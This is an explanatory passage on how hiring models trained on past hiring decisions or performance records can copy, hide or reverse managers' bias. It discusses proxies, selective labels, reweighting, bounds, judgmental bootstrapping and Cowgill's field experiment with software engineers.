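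Rambachan and Roth prove that the more biased a manager is against a group, the lower the group's scores from a model trained on that manager's hiring decisions. The same holds for a model trained on job performance if everyone who wasn't hired is counted as a failure. A model trained only on the performance of people who were hired behaves differently, and has other problems. They illustrate the results with records of New York police searches, which they altered to simulate different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias grew, models trained on the decision to search, or on data that counted everyone not searched as carrying nothing, placed more African Americans in the top half of predicted risk.

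Even if gender is deleted from the data, a model can still use a proxy, which is any recorded fact correlated with the deleted one. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of race in the United States, where segregation means that someone's neighbourhood or high school can be closely correlated with their race.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women have the résumé described above, and 100 of the women also list an activity with the word "women's" in its name. The manager hired 7% of those 100 women and 12% of the other 900 people, who include all the men. A model trained on these decisions without a gender column will therefore give a lower score to anyone whose résumé contains that word.

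With this single proxy, deleting gender removes most of the gap, leaving men with an average of 11.8% and women with 10.8%. Most of the women benefit, but the 100 who listed the activity still get the full penalty. Résumés also contain many other clues, such as colleges, sports, career breaks and writing style. The more accurately these clues together identify gender, the closer the scores return to 16% and 7%. Rambachan and Roth note that deleting the group column changes nothing if the remaining data identify the group perfectly.

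If the identification is imperfect, deleting inputs can have unexpected effects. Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from a model that gave extra credit to unfamiliar kinds of applicant. The Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants fell from 24% to 14%, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%.

A vendor can also look for proxies to delete, but when a model is trained to predict past hiring decisions, it is hard to know which ones should go. A word may predict invitations to interview because it indicates a useful skill, or because recruiters liked the sort of people who use it. Either would make the model more accurate at predicting invitations, so accuracy can't distinguish between them. Li and colleagues mention a press report about a résumé-screening model that raised applicants' scores most for being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Few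 employers would believe that either makes someone better at the job, but it is harder to tell whether most other résumé features are relevant.

### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known example of proxies in hiring is a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate candidates from one to five stars. The details come from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on interviews with five anonymous sources familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people created 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models covered some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

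By 2015, Amazon had realised that its résumé-screening tool wasn't treating men and women equally for software and other technical jobs. Its training data consisted of ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club, and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to ignore these terms, but this didn't guarantee that they wouldn't sort candidates unfairly in other ways. The models also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

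The models gave little weight to common technical skills, such as the ability to write particular programming languages. This is expected of a model trained to tell applicants apart, because a skill that nearly every applicant lists can't help predict whom recruiters chose, even if the job requires it. Differences in wording can then have more influence than they should.

Dastin's report doesn't establish that models copy biased hiring decisions, though the case is often cited as proof. It describes the models as learning from patterns in résumés submitted to the company but doesn't name the training label. If the label was a past hiring decision, the models may have learned managers' preferences. If the models instead scored candidates on their resemblance to past applicants, they could have produced the same result without any biased decision, because a large majority of those applicants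 were men.

Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results, according to Dastin's sources. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### What vendors disclose about their training labels

Employers who buy a hiring model often can't tell from public information what it predicts. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues searched the websites of 18 vendors, including their reports and webinars, in April 2019. The vendors sold automated pre-employment assessments that used questions, games or recorded video.

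Eight of the vendors built assessments from data on a client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client choose what to predict, and gave performance reviews, sales figures and length of stay as examples. These are performance labels, so the survey doesn't show that most assessment vendors trained on hiring decisions. Other vendors either combined applicants' scores on a set of qualities into a "fit" score, using a client-specific formula, or didn't explicitly say what they were predicting.

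Raghavan and colleagues list no information about validity for 13 of the 18 vendors. One of the other five, Good&Co, published fairly rigorous studies of its psychological questionnaire, but nothing similar for the algorithm that recommended candidates for culture fit. By contrast, 15 vendors mentioned bias. Two of them, HireVue and pymetrics, said that when they found adverse impact, they removed inputs closely correlated with a protected attribute or gave them less weight, and reported little loss of accuracy. This can reduce the influence of proxies, but it doesn't show that the remaining inputs predict performance.

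Raghavan and colleagues left out job boards and tools that didn't offer an assessment, and they looked only at public statements, so vendors may have done more validation than they published. Li and colleagues describe training on recruiters' interview decisions as a common approach, but don't say how many vendors use it.

Newer disclosures cover some of the platforms that the 2019 survey left out. Zhao and Wei found that 51job, a Chinese recruitment site, lists résumés, searches, clicks, applications and the listings users were shown among the data it uses for predictions and rankings. A talent-search system described in 2025 learned from how often recruiters clicked on candidates, how often those clicks led to further action, and how relevant the résumés were. In an online test, it raised the rate at which clicks led to further action by 17%. Zhao and Wei accept this as evidence that the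 system changed behaviour on the platform, but not that it improved hiring quality.

Regulators can learn things that vendors don't publish. The UK Information Commissioner's Office audited providers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations in 2024. Zhao and Wei report that the office found some tools let users filter candidates by protected attributes and some inferred candidates' gender or ethnicity. The audits did not compare the tools' predictive accuracy.

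Clicks are an even weaker label than invitations. A recruiter can click only on candidates the platform displays, is more likely to notice those near the top, and may have seen only a name and a job title. If the platform trains on those clicks, the next model partly learns the platform's own earlier rankings.

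## Does training on performance records instead solve the problem?

Performance records are closer to what the benefits office wants to predict than past hiring decisions are. But most of them are also human judgements, and the office has them only for the people it hired.

### Agreement between supervisors

*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) found an average correlation of .52 between different supervisors' ratings of the same employees, which became the usual figure for correcting validity estimates. About three quarters of the people in that average came from one very large study.

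Two newer reviews both estimate interrater reliability at .65. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, object that earlier estimates often compared a direct supervisor with someone in a different position, such as a more senior leader. They kept only the 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the employee. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) used 132 samples and weighted them so that large studies did not dominate. It found .68 for non-managerial jobs and .57 for managerial ones, and it advises against using one average for all jobs. Replacing .52 with .65 lowers every corrected validity correlation by about 11%.

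Other studies suggest that ratings contain much less information about the employee. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed two groups of more than 2,000 managers, with each manager rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The raters' individual habits accounted for 62% of the variance in ratings in one group and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues) reported similar results for ratings by supervisors alone, with over 49% of the variance linked to the rater and over 27% to a general effect of the employee.

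These results are hard to reconcile with an agreement of .65, which means that at most 35% of the variance can be specific to one rater. Differences in study design may explain part of the gap. Scullen and colleagues used raters who knew the managers from different positions, and Jackson and colleagues analysed ratings of separate behaviours, which are probably noisier than overall scores.

Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, argue from such figures that hiring tests deserve more credit. Applicants haven't met their future supervisors, so a test can't predict those supervisors' quirks. A test that correlates .20 with ratings explains only 4% of their variance. But if only 20% to 30% of that variance comes from differences between the people rated, the test explains 13% to 20% of that part. By the same reasoning, if the part is 25%,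 a model that predicted it perfectly would correlate only .50 with the ratings. A low correlation may therefore come from poor ratings, but an employer can't assume this, because a poor model would produce the same result.

Some disagreement between supervisors may also be informative. Jackson and colleagues give the example of one supervisor who mostly sees an employee with clients and another who sees the same employee managing logistics. The employee could be better at one than the other, so both ratings could be right, and the benefits office would learn more by averaging them. Even if the disagreement is only noise, averaging the two ratings raises reliability from .65 to about .79.

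### Errors that more data won't remove

Random noise in performance ratings mostly means a model needs more data. To estimate how well a certain kind of applicant performs, the office would need about one and a half times as many records at a reliability of .65 as with perfect ratings, and almost twice as many at .52. Errors that follow a pattern do more damage, because a model can learn the pattern as if it were performance.

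Differences in how leniently supervisors rate their staff are one source of such patterns. Suppose the staff at the office's two branches work equally well, but the supervisor at the first branch gives an average rating of 4.2 and the supervisor at the second gives 3.6. If most staff at the first branch went to North College, the model will learn to predict better performance from North College graduates. Foster and colleagues suggest including an estimate of each rater's leniency in the analysis. The simplest way is to subtract each supervisor's average from the ratings they gave, but this removes a true difference if the first branch has better staff. To tell leniency from better performance, the office needs employees who have worked under both supervisors, or a second measure of performance.

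Ratings of separate qualities also suffer from halo, the tendency to let a general impression of someone affect every rating. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, drew on 90 years of studies and found that halo inflated the correlations between rated qualities by 33% when supervisors did the rating and by 63% when peers did. After they removed halo and other errors, a general factor still accounted for 60% of the variance, so people who do one part of a job well tend to do the other parts well. This gives some support for training on an overall rating. There is less reason to train separate models on ratings of accuracy and courtesy. The two models might be nearly the same, since the differences between specific qualities accounted for only 1% to 11% of the variance in Jackson and colleagues' data.

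High agreement between supervisors' ratings doesn't rule out bias against a group. Foster and colleagues point out that a shared bias makes supervisors' ratings agree more. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Benson and colleagues in which managers wrongly judged women to have less potential within the firm. A model trained on judgements like these would tend to favour men, and testing it against further judgements by the same managers would make it look accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that customer ratings can carry the same risk.

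### Output, sales, promotion and length of stay

An employer can avoid some of these problems by training on other records, but each leaves something out.

| Performance label | What it captures | What it misses or mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's rating | Many parts of the job, including those nobody counts | Leniency, halo, the supervisor's preferences |
| Output | The amount of work done | Errors, the difficulty of each case, help given to colleagues |
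| Sales | The revenue a worker brings in | Differences in territory or season, whether customers come back |
| Promotion | Managers' view of someone over a longer period | The number of vacancies, managers' preferences |
| Length of stay | Savings on hiring and training | The quality of the work, the reason for leaving |

Even simple jobs have no obvious measure of output. For a shop cashier, Kleinberg and colleagues list how often the till balances, how often the cashier arrives on time, how often customers return, and total sales. A police force that trains a model on arrests will favour applicants who would make many arrests over those who would build good relations with residents.

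The choice of performance measure can also change which group looks better. A data-entry firm could count the data each person enters or, if it considers an unused computer a waste, the hours each person is at work. Kleinberg and colleagues note that differences in home life may lead men and women to work different hours. They also cite research on financial analysts in which men's earnings forecasts seemed slightly more accurate on average, while women had better professional reputations.

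The benefits office would have to decide how to weigh speed against accuracy. Suppose Ana processes 20 claims a day and gets one wrong, while a colleague processes 24 and gets 3.6 wrong on average. The colleague completes more claims correctly, 20.4 to Ana's 19. But if correcting each mistake takes as long as processing two new claims, Ana's net contribution is 17 claims and the colleague's is 13.2. A model trained on the number of claims processed would favour applicants who resemble the colleague.

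Promotions are much like hiring labels, because managers decide on them and vacancies limit how many people they can promote. Length of stay is more objective, but unless the records give the reason for leaving, they don't distinguish someone who left for a better job from someone who was dismissed. Current staff also have no final length of stay, and if a vendor uses their time in the job so far, recent recruits will look like people who leave quickly.

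Accurate output counts also reflect the workplace. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a firm's hostile treatment of women lowers their productivity. A model trained on the firm's output records will predict lower productivity for new female applicants, and that prediction may be right as long as the firm treats women the same way. The firm can't use the model to learn how well those applicants would do if it treated them better.

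### Records exist only for people who were hired

Even if the office finds a measure it trusts, it has no performance records for the applicants it rejected. This is called the selective labels problem, and it also arises in lending. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, describe a lender that never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid a loan.

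A simple example shows what can go wrong. An office has 400 applicants. Half have good résumés and half have bad ones, and half of each group interview well while the rest interview badly, so there are 100 applicants with each combination. A good résumé adds one point of job performance, and so does a good interview. The office hires everyone with a good résumé, a good interview or both.

| Résumé | Interview | Performance | Hired? |
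|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 2 | Yes |
| Good | Bad | 1 | Yes |
| Bad | Good | 1 | Yes |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | No |

Among all applicants, those with good résumés average 1.5 points and those with bad résumés average 0.5, so a good résumé is worth 1 point. Among the people hired, those with good résumés still average 1.5. But everyone hired with a bad résumé had a good interview, so this group averages 1. A good résumé therefore seems to be worth only 0.5 points.

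A model trained on the hired people's résumés and performance will learn the 0.5. It would learn the same from 300 hires or three million, because the people missing from the data are not a random sample. If the office then used the model to hire without interviews, the office would expect new staff with bad résumés to average 1 point, but they would average 0.5.

The error can also change who gets the job. Suppose that passing a typing test adds 0.7 points, and that managers ignored the test when hiring. Passing will still add the full 0.7 points among hires. The model will then prefer someone with a bad résumé who passed the test to someone with a good résumé who failed it, although the second person would average 1.5 points and the first only 1.2.

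A useful quality can even look harmful. If a good interview added three points instead of one, and the office hired by the same rule, people hired with good résumés would average 2.5 and those hired with bad résumés would average 3.

This happens because managers used information that the database lacks. If the office had recorded interview results, a model could compare hires who had the same interview result but different résumés, and vice versa. It would find that a good interview and a good résumé are each worth one point. It would still have no records for people with neither, so to predict their performance it would have to assume that the two effects add up in the same way for people the office never hires.

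### When biased hiring makes a model favour the group managers disfavoured

Performance records exist only for people who were hired, and this problem of selective labels can reverse a bias. When managers hold one group to a higher standard, as in Rambachan and Roth's model, the members of that group who get hired tend to perform better than other hires with similar résumés. An AI trained on the hires' performance will learn to favour that group.

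In the earlier example, men and women had the same résumé, but the cut-off was 4.0 for men and 4.25 for women. If the manager's estimates are right on average, the men hired will perform at 4.26 on average and the women at 4.47. The table shows the scores that different training labels would produce.

| What the model learns to predict | Score for men | Score for women |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the manager hired the applicant | 0.16 | 0.07 |
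| Performance, counting everyone not hired as zero | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Performance, using only people who were hired | 4.26 | 4.47 |

The first two models copy the manager's bias against women, and the third reverses it. The reversal grows with the manager's bias. If the cut-off for women had been 4.5, the third model would have given them a score of 4.69.

The third model overestimates the men by 0.76 and the women by 0.97, since both groups would average 3.5 if the office hired everyone with this résumé. Rambachan and Roth also distinguish between favouring a group and predicting its performance correctly. As managers become more biased against a group, the model's predictions for that group become more favourable and less accurate.

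Rambachan and Roth's police data show the same pattern, except that bias here adds people to the data instead of keeping them out. Biased officers search more African Americans, including many who look low-risk, so a smaller share of those searches finds contraband. In the simulation, a model trained on the results of searches placed fewer African Americans in the top half of predicted risk as the officers' bias grew. The officers' stated reasons for each stop served as the information the model could not see.

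The reversal depends on several conditions. The model must learn only from people whose performance the employer observed. Managers must have used some information about performance that the data don't record. They must discriminate by setting a higher bar for one group, which economists call taste-based discrimination, while still preferring, within each group, the applicants they expect to do best. Random mistakes in their estimates don't overturn the result, as long as the mistakes are unrelated to performance and follow a suitably regular distribution. Rambachan and Roth say that other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotypes or less reliable judgements about one group, may have different effects.

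The employer must also measure performance without bias. In the example above, a supervisor who rated women 0.21 points too low would cancel women's advantage, and a larger error would put them behind men. This condition is hard to meet when the labels are supervisors' ratings, particularly if the supervisors share the hiring managers' attitudes.

Finally, the model must be able to tell the groups apart, either from a recorded attribute or from proxies for it. If the proxies are imperfect, a higher bar for women can raise men's average score more than women's, or the reverse, depending on which women it keeps out. Under the same theory, the model will score a group lower if managers favour it, because members hired under a lower bar will perform less well on average.

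Kleinberg and colleagues describe a case in which biased hiring misleads a model in the opposite direction. A man in charge of hiring feels threatened by very competent women, so he hires only women whose interviews were below average. If interviews predict performance, the women he hires will do worse than other women with the same résumés. A model trained on their performance will underestimate women.

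With the numbers from the last example, suppose the manager hires men with estimated performance above 4.0 and women with estimated performance below 3.5. The men hired will average 4.26 and the women 3.10, although the male and female applicants were equally good. Both this manager and the one in Rambachan and Roth's example discriminate against women, use information missing from the database and leave accurate performance records, but Rambachan and Roth's manager picks the best women and this one avoids them.

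An employer therefore can't predict a model's bias just from knowing that past managers were biased. The employer also needs to know how those managers chose among applicants from the disfavoured group. Hires' performance alone doesn't show this, because women who outperform men with similar résumés may have been held to a higher standard or may be better at the job.

Discrimination also leaves the employer with less data on the group it discriminates against. If the office applied its cut-offs of 4.0 for men and 4.25 for women to 1,000 of each, it would have records for about 159 men and 67 women. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that predictions will be less accurate for the smaller group, which can hurt good applicants even when the average prediction is right.

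### Reweighting the records

Several statistical methods are designed to adjust for the missing records. They all assume the performance measure is accurate, so they can't correct biased ratings.

Reweighting gives more weight to hired people who resemble the applicants the office usually rejected. An employee whose recorded facts gave them a one-in-four chance of being hired counts as four people, representing themselves and three rejected applicants. The method assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded facts, those hired are no better or worse on average than those rejected. It also assumes that every kind of applicant had some chance of being hired.

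The résumé example violates the first assumption. The office hired everyone with a good résumé, so each of them counts once. It hired half of those with bad résumés, so each of those hires counts twice. Weighting lowers the average performance of hires from 1.33 points to 1.25, but the true average among applicants is 1.00. A good résumé still seems to be worth 0.5 points, because doubling the weight of people with bad résumés and good interviews adds no information about people with bad résumés and bad interviews.

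If the office had recorded the interviews, the second assumption would fail instead. The office hired nobody with both a bad résumé and a bad interview, so the performance records include no such employees to give more weight to.

The first assumption is more plausible for résumé screening, where Li and colleagues use it, because the data include nearly everything the screeners saw. It is harder to defend once managers have met the applicants. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use reweighting to estimate how far an employer or other institution can improve a model's accuracy without making it less fair. They warn that accuracy measured only on people with known outcomes can be misleading, and may appear highest where the missing outcomes matter most.

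### Comparing lenient and strict managers

Another method uses differences in how strict hiring managers are. If a large employer assigns applicants to managers at random, each manager sees a similar pool, and lenient managers hire some people whom strict ones would reject. Researchers have used the same idea to study bail, where courts assign defendants to judges who differ in how readily they release people.

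Suppose a strict manager hires 20% of applicants with a certain résumé, and 80% of those hired perform well. A lenient manager hires 50%, of whom 70% perform well. The strict manager has therefore found good performers equal to 16% of the pool, and the lenient one has found 35%. If the lenient manager would hire everyone the strict one would, the extra 30% of applicants include good performers equal to 19% of the pool:

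share of the extra hires who perform well = (35% − 16%) / (50% − 20%) = 63%

This comparison provides evidence about people whom a strict manager would turn down, even if managers relied on unrecorded impressions. It requires managers who differ in strictness and applicants who are assigned to them at random, or nearly so. The choice of manager must also affect performance only through the hiring decision. If the lenient manager trains new staff especially well or rates them generously, the figure will be too high.

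The result covers only people on whom the two managers would disagree. For the same formula to hold for everyone with that résumé, according to Chen and colleagues, the difference between managers in an applicant's chance of being hired must be uncorrelated with the unrecorded qualities that affect performance. They consider this condition too strong to assume in general. In the example, it would require 57% of the applicants whom both managers reject to be good performers, which no record can confirm.

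### Settling for a range

When those assumptions are too strong, researchers can calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data. Based on the strict manager's records, at least 16% of applicants with this résumé would perform well, and the figure would be 96% if everyone this manager rejected would also have done well. The lenient manager's records give a range of 35% to 85%, which lies entirely within the first. Because both managers saw similar pools, the narrower range applies to both.

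Calculating this range requires no assumptions about how managers chose, except that applicants were randomly assigned to managers and that the manager doesn't affect performance. But the range is wide, and the employer can't safely rank two kinds of applicant whose ranges overlap. It narrows as the most lenient manager hires a larger share of applicants, so it is least useful for jobs with hundreds of applicants per post. If even the most lenient manager hires only 5%, the range covers 95 percentage points.

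Wide bounds can still help with some decisions. Chen and colleagues train models to limit the worst error that the bounds allow, rather than treating one guess about the missing outcomes as true. Liu and colleagues show that, for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they can sometimes prove that an existing model could be better. They can then build an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

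### Hiring some people to find out

The most direct remedy is to hire some of the people whose performance is unknown. The Texas legislature did this unintentionally when it made the Houston medical school admit 50 students the school had ranked low. An employer could do it on purpose by filling a small share of posts at random from applicants who meet the basic requirements. If it normally hires the top 20% on a score with a validity of .42, a random hire's expected performance is about 0.59 standard deviations below that of a usual hire. Filling one post in 20 at random therefore lowers the average by only 0.03 standard deviations.

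An employer can also choose applicants it would learn more from than a random hire. Suppose two kinds of applicant both have a predicted rating of 3.5, but the first prediction rests on 200 past hires and the second on five. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the standard errors are 0.07 and 0.45. The upper confidence bound method ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate, such as the prediction plus two standard errors. The estimates are then 3.64 and 4.39, so the employer hires someone of the second kind and adds the result to its data. As records accumulate, the amount added for uncertainty shrinks, and the employer stops choosing that kind of applicant unless they do well.

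This doesn't work if managers interview the uncertain candidates and reject those they don't like, because unrecorded impressions then again decide whose performance the employer sees. Supervisors also shouldn't know which employees were experimental hires, since they might train or rate them differently. An employer might reasonably refuse to experiment in jobs where a poor performer could seriously harm someone.

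Small employers will struggle to learn much this way. With 25 hires of one kind, the standard error of their average performance is still 0.2 standard deviations. A firm that hires 500 people a year for similar jobs could reach 25 within a year by setting aside 5% of its posts. The benefits office would need 25 rounds of recruitment if it set aside one of its eight posts each time.

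## Can a model choose better than the managers it learned from?

Few employers have enough performance records to train a model well, so many will be tempted to use their records of interviews and offers instead. A model trained on those records predicts what managers would decide, but it may still choose better than they do by leaving out most of their inconsistency. A formula built from an expert's past judgements usually beats the expert for this reason.

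### A formula built from the judge

Suppose a manager at the benefits office reads applicants' files and scores them, and the scores have a validity of .19. A vendor trains a model to predict those scores from the same files, and on new applicants its predictions correlate .70 with the manager's scores. As the earlier bounds showed, these two correlations leave the model's validity almost completely open. An assumption about the rest of the manager's score settles it. If everything the model can't predict is noise, such as the effect of a bad mood, then in standard deviations

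manager's score = .70 × model's score + .71 × noise

The noise is unrelated to performance, so the manager's validity is .70 times the model's. The model's validity is therefore

.19 / .70 = .27

Hiring the top 20% by the model's scores would raise average performance by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for hiring by the manager's scores.

The result depends heavily on that assumption, which fails if the manager noticed something useful that the model ignores. If the unpredicted part of the manager's score correlates just .08 with performance, the model's validity falls to .19 and its advantage disappears. The formula also gives a larger improvement when the model imitates the manager less accurately. If the model's scores correlated .50 with the manager's instead of .70, the formula would put the model's validity at .38. That is correct if the manager's inconsistency causes the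 low agreement, but agreement will also be low if the model misses useful information.

Psychologists separate these possibilities with the lens model equation, which Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, use to explain why experts' hiring judgements go wrong:

judge's validity = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Rs, which is .70 in the example, is how closely a weighted sum of the recorded facts reproduces the judge's scores. Re is how closely the best weighted sum predicts performance, and G is the correlation between the two sums. C is the correlation between the parts of the judge's scores and of performance that these sums leave unexplained, so it reflects useful knowledge that the sums miss. A formula that uses the judge's weights has a validity of G × Re. If that is positive and C is zero, the formula beats any judge who is less than perfectly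 consistent. Yu and Kuncel cite a 2008 review which found that the useful knowledge such formulas miss tends to be very small.

Psychologists use the term "bootstrapping" for replacing a judge with a formula built from the judge's own decisions. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to a 1923 article in which Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, proposed modelling how judges rate corn. In Goldberg's 1970 study, 29 clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from personality test profiles, and formulas built from their diagnoses were more accurate than 26 of the psychologists. Wiggins and Kohen asked psychology students to predict other students' first-year graduate grades, and formulas built from these predictions were more accurate than every judge.

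The one published exception Dawes knew of was a 1976 study by Libby, in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers were right about 74% of the firms, and formulas modeling each officer's judgments were right about 72%. But some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them before building the formulas, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they modeled. A model of a judge can therefore be less accurate than the judge because its inputs were poorly scaled.

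*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) reviews studies from psychology, education, personnel, marketing and finance. The formula was more accurate than the unaided expert in eight comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. The review recommends the method where judgements are unreliable but have some validity, and where outcome data are missing or poor. Many employers are in that position. Where good outcome data exist, the review recommends using those instead.

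### Would any consistent formula do as well?

A formula may outperform the judge it was modeled on for reasons unrelated to the judge's skill. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even formulas with random weights did better than real judges, as long as each fact counted in the right direction.

Yu and Kuncel tested this on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, a financial services provider (A) and a food retailer (B). Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates between 1980 and 1999, using interviews, group discussions, tests and a simulated in-tray. They rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and gave an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared that overall rating with several ways of adding up the same seven ratings. In one, they drew seven positive weights at random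 and applied them to every candidate. In another, they drew new weights for each candidate. They repeated both procedures 10,000 times. The table shows average correlations with supervisors' ratings of later performance.

| How the seven ratings were combined | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's overall judgement | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
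| The same random weights for everyone | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |

When every candidate got the same random weights, those weights beat the experts in 77% of draws at Company A and in all draws at Company B. Yu and Kuncel tested the best weights on the same candidates they had used to calculate them, so the results overstate how well those weights would work in practice. In the first Company B sample, random weights redrawn for each candidate matched the experts on average, but Yu and Kuncel report that these weights beat the experts in only 8% of draws. This is puzzling, because about half would be expected.

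Range restriction may explain part of the experts' poor results. If the companies hired largely on the overall rating, range restriction would lower that rating's correlation the most. But the gap at Company B is wide, and the experts probably knew more about the candidates than the seven ratings recorded.

The formulas still relied on the experts, who produced the seven ratings. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing what to look for and recording it, but bad at combining that information. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. The doctors' overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did.

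If the benefits office already has five interview ratings and a work sample score for each applicant, it has little reason to model its managers. Weighting the scores equally provides the same consistency as a model without copying the managers' preferences. Past decisions are more useful when the data are raw, such as the text of a résumé. Nobody knows in advance which of thousands of words should count for or against an applicant, and a model can learn this from recruiters' and interviewers' past decisions.

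### Bias that managers share

Averaging over many decisions removes only the errors that vary from one decision to the next. Suppose all the office's managers take 0.3 points off the score of anyone from South College, and each score also contains random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. When two equally good applicants compete, one from each college, the South College applicant gets the higher score 34% of the time. A model trained on many such scores will learn the 0.3-point penalty and average out the random error. If the two applicants are otherwise alike, the model will always score the one from South College lower.

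Consistency has therefore made the bias worse in practice, although the managers' preference hasn't changed. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) develops a theory of when a model worsens bias in this way and when it corrects it. In the theory, recruiters choose whom to interview, and they prefer one type of applicant even though the other type is more likely to pass. Their choices also vary at random. The model learns from a record of who received an offer, which counts applicants who weren't interviewed as a "no".

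The earlier example of two colleges fits this theory. Recruiters invited 30 applicants from North College and 10 from South College, though interviewers made offers to 17% of those invited from North and 30% of those invited from South. The table compares those recruiters with less consistent ones, who invite 24 from North and 16 from South. The comparison assumes that uninvited applicants would have done as well in interviews as invited applicants from the same college.

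| | More consistent recruiters | Less consistent recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Invited from North / South | 30 / 10 | 24 / 16 |
| Offers to North / South | 5 / 3 | 4 / 4.8 |
| College with the higher score from the model | North | South |
| Offers from 40 interviews if recruiters choose | 8 | 8.8 |
| Offers from 40 interviews if the model chooses | 6.7 | 12 |

The model trained on the first set of recruiters sends all 40 invitations to North College and does worse than they did. The model trained on the second set sends them all to South College and does much better. Like a small experiment, the recruiters' lapses showed how well South College applicants could do.

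When the two groups are the same size, the model favours the better one if that group's share of past invitations is above

weaker group's pass rate / (weaker group's pass rate + better group's pass rate)

This comes to 36% in the example. If 60% of South College interviewees had received offers, 22% of the invitations would have been enough, so a model can correct a more serious mistake even when recruiters are less inconsistent. If recruiters never invite anyone from South College, the model copies them exactly.

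Even a model that ranks the colleges correctly will usually underrate the better one. South College applicants are 1.8 times as likely to pass an interview, but in the less consistent recruiters' records they received only 1.2 times as many offers. This matters when the model weighs the college against other facts, such as experience.

Cowgill assumes that anything recruiters notice but the data don't record is unrelated to an applicant's ability. If recruiters picked the best South College applicants for reasons missing from the data, the 30% pass rate would overstate how well the rest would do. The interviewers must also be reasonably fair. If they mark South College applicants down heavily enough, inconsistency among recruiters won't correct the records.

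The theory implies that a model has the least chance of improving on recruiters whose decisions are consistent. Those decisions are also the easiest to predict, so a vendor's accuracy figures may be highest for these recruiters if accuracy means matching past decisions. The same reasoning counts against training only on expert recruiters' decisions, if experts are more consistent than other people but no less biased.

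### A field experiment with software engineers

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a model of this kind at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained it on several hundred thousand applications from a four-year period to predict who would receive an offer. The inputs were education, work history, listed skills and the other words on the résumé, which gave more than a million variables per application. The designers counted everyone who hadn't received an offer as a "no", including people nobody had interviewed. This is the same training label that seemed unpromising in the college example.

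Over about a year, the model scored some 40,000 new applications. It gave about 800 applicants at least a 10% chance of an offer, and the company guaranteed interviews to a random half of them. Recruiters screened the other half as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

Recruiters chose about half of the 800 applicants for interview without the model's help. The guarantee raised the share interviewed by about 30 percentage points, and most of the remaining applicants withdrew. The additional interviewees were all people the model favoured and recruiters would have rejected, most often for lacking qualifications. The guarantee also raised the share of applicants with an offer by about 11 points. Cowgill divided this increase by the increase in interviews and estimated that 37% of the additional interviewees passed.

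They were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than applicants whom both the model and the recruiters favoured. They also accepted about 87% of their offers, a higher share than other candidates did, and were less likely to mention competing offers. They were more often women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, or people without a referral or previous experience.

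Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive than other engineers, measured by lines of code added and deleted per day. This is a crude measure, since a good programmer may solve a problem with fewer lines, so Cowgill counted both additions and deletions. The company's engineers also reviewed one another's code for quality, and the company did not reward people for writing more lines, so engineers had little reason to pad their work.

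Interviewers rated the model's candidates higher for culture fit and leadership but no higher for general aptitude. This is surprising because the model's only input was résumés. Little is known about how valid interviewers' fit ratings are, so the productivity figures are better evidence that these people were good hires.

Cowgill also tested whether recruiters knew anything that the model had missed. When an applicant was guaranteed an interview, recruiters were told that the model had approved the applicant. They then said whether they agreed and gave the applicant a score from 1 to 5. Their scores helped predict who would pass the interviews, but added nothing once Cowgill accounted for the model's score. Recruiters may have had less to add because they already knew the model's decision. They agreed with it 85% of the time, compared with 60% when they judged similar applicants without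 knowing it.

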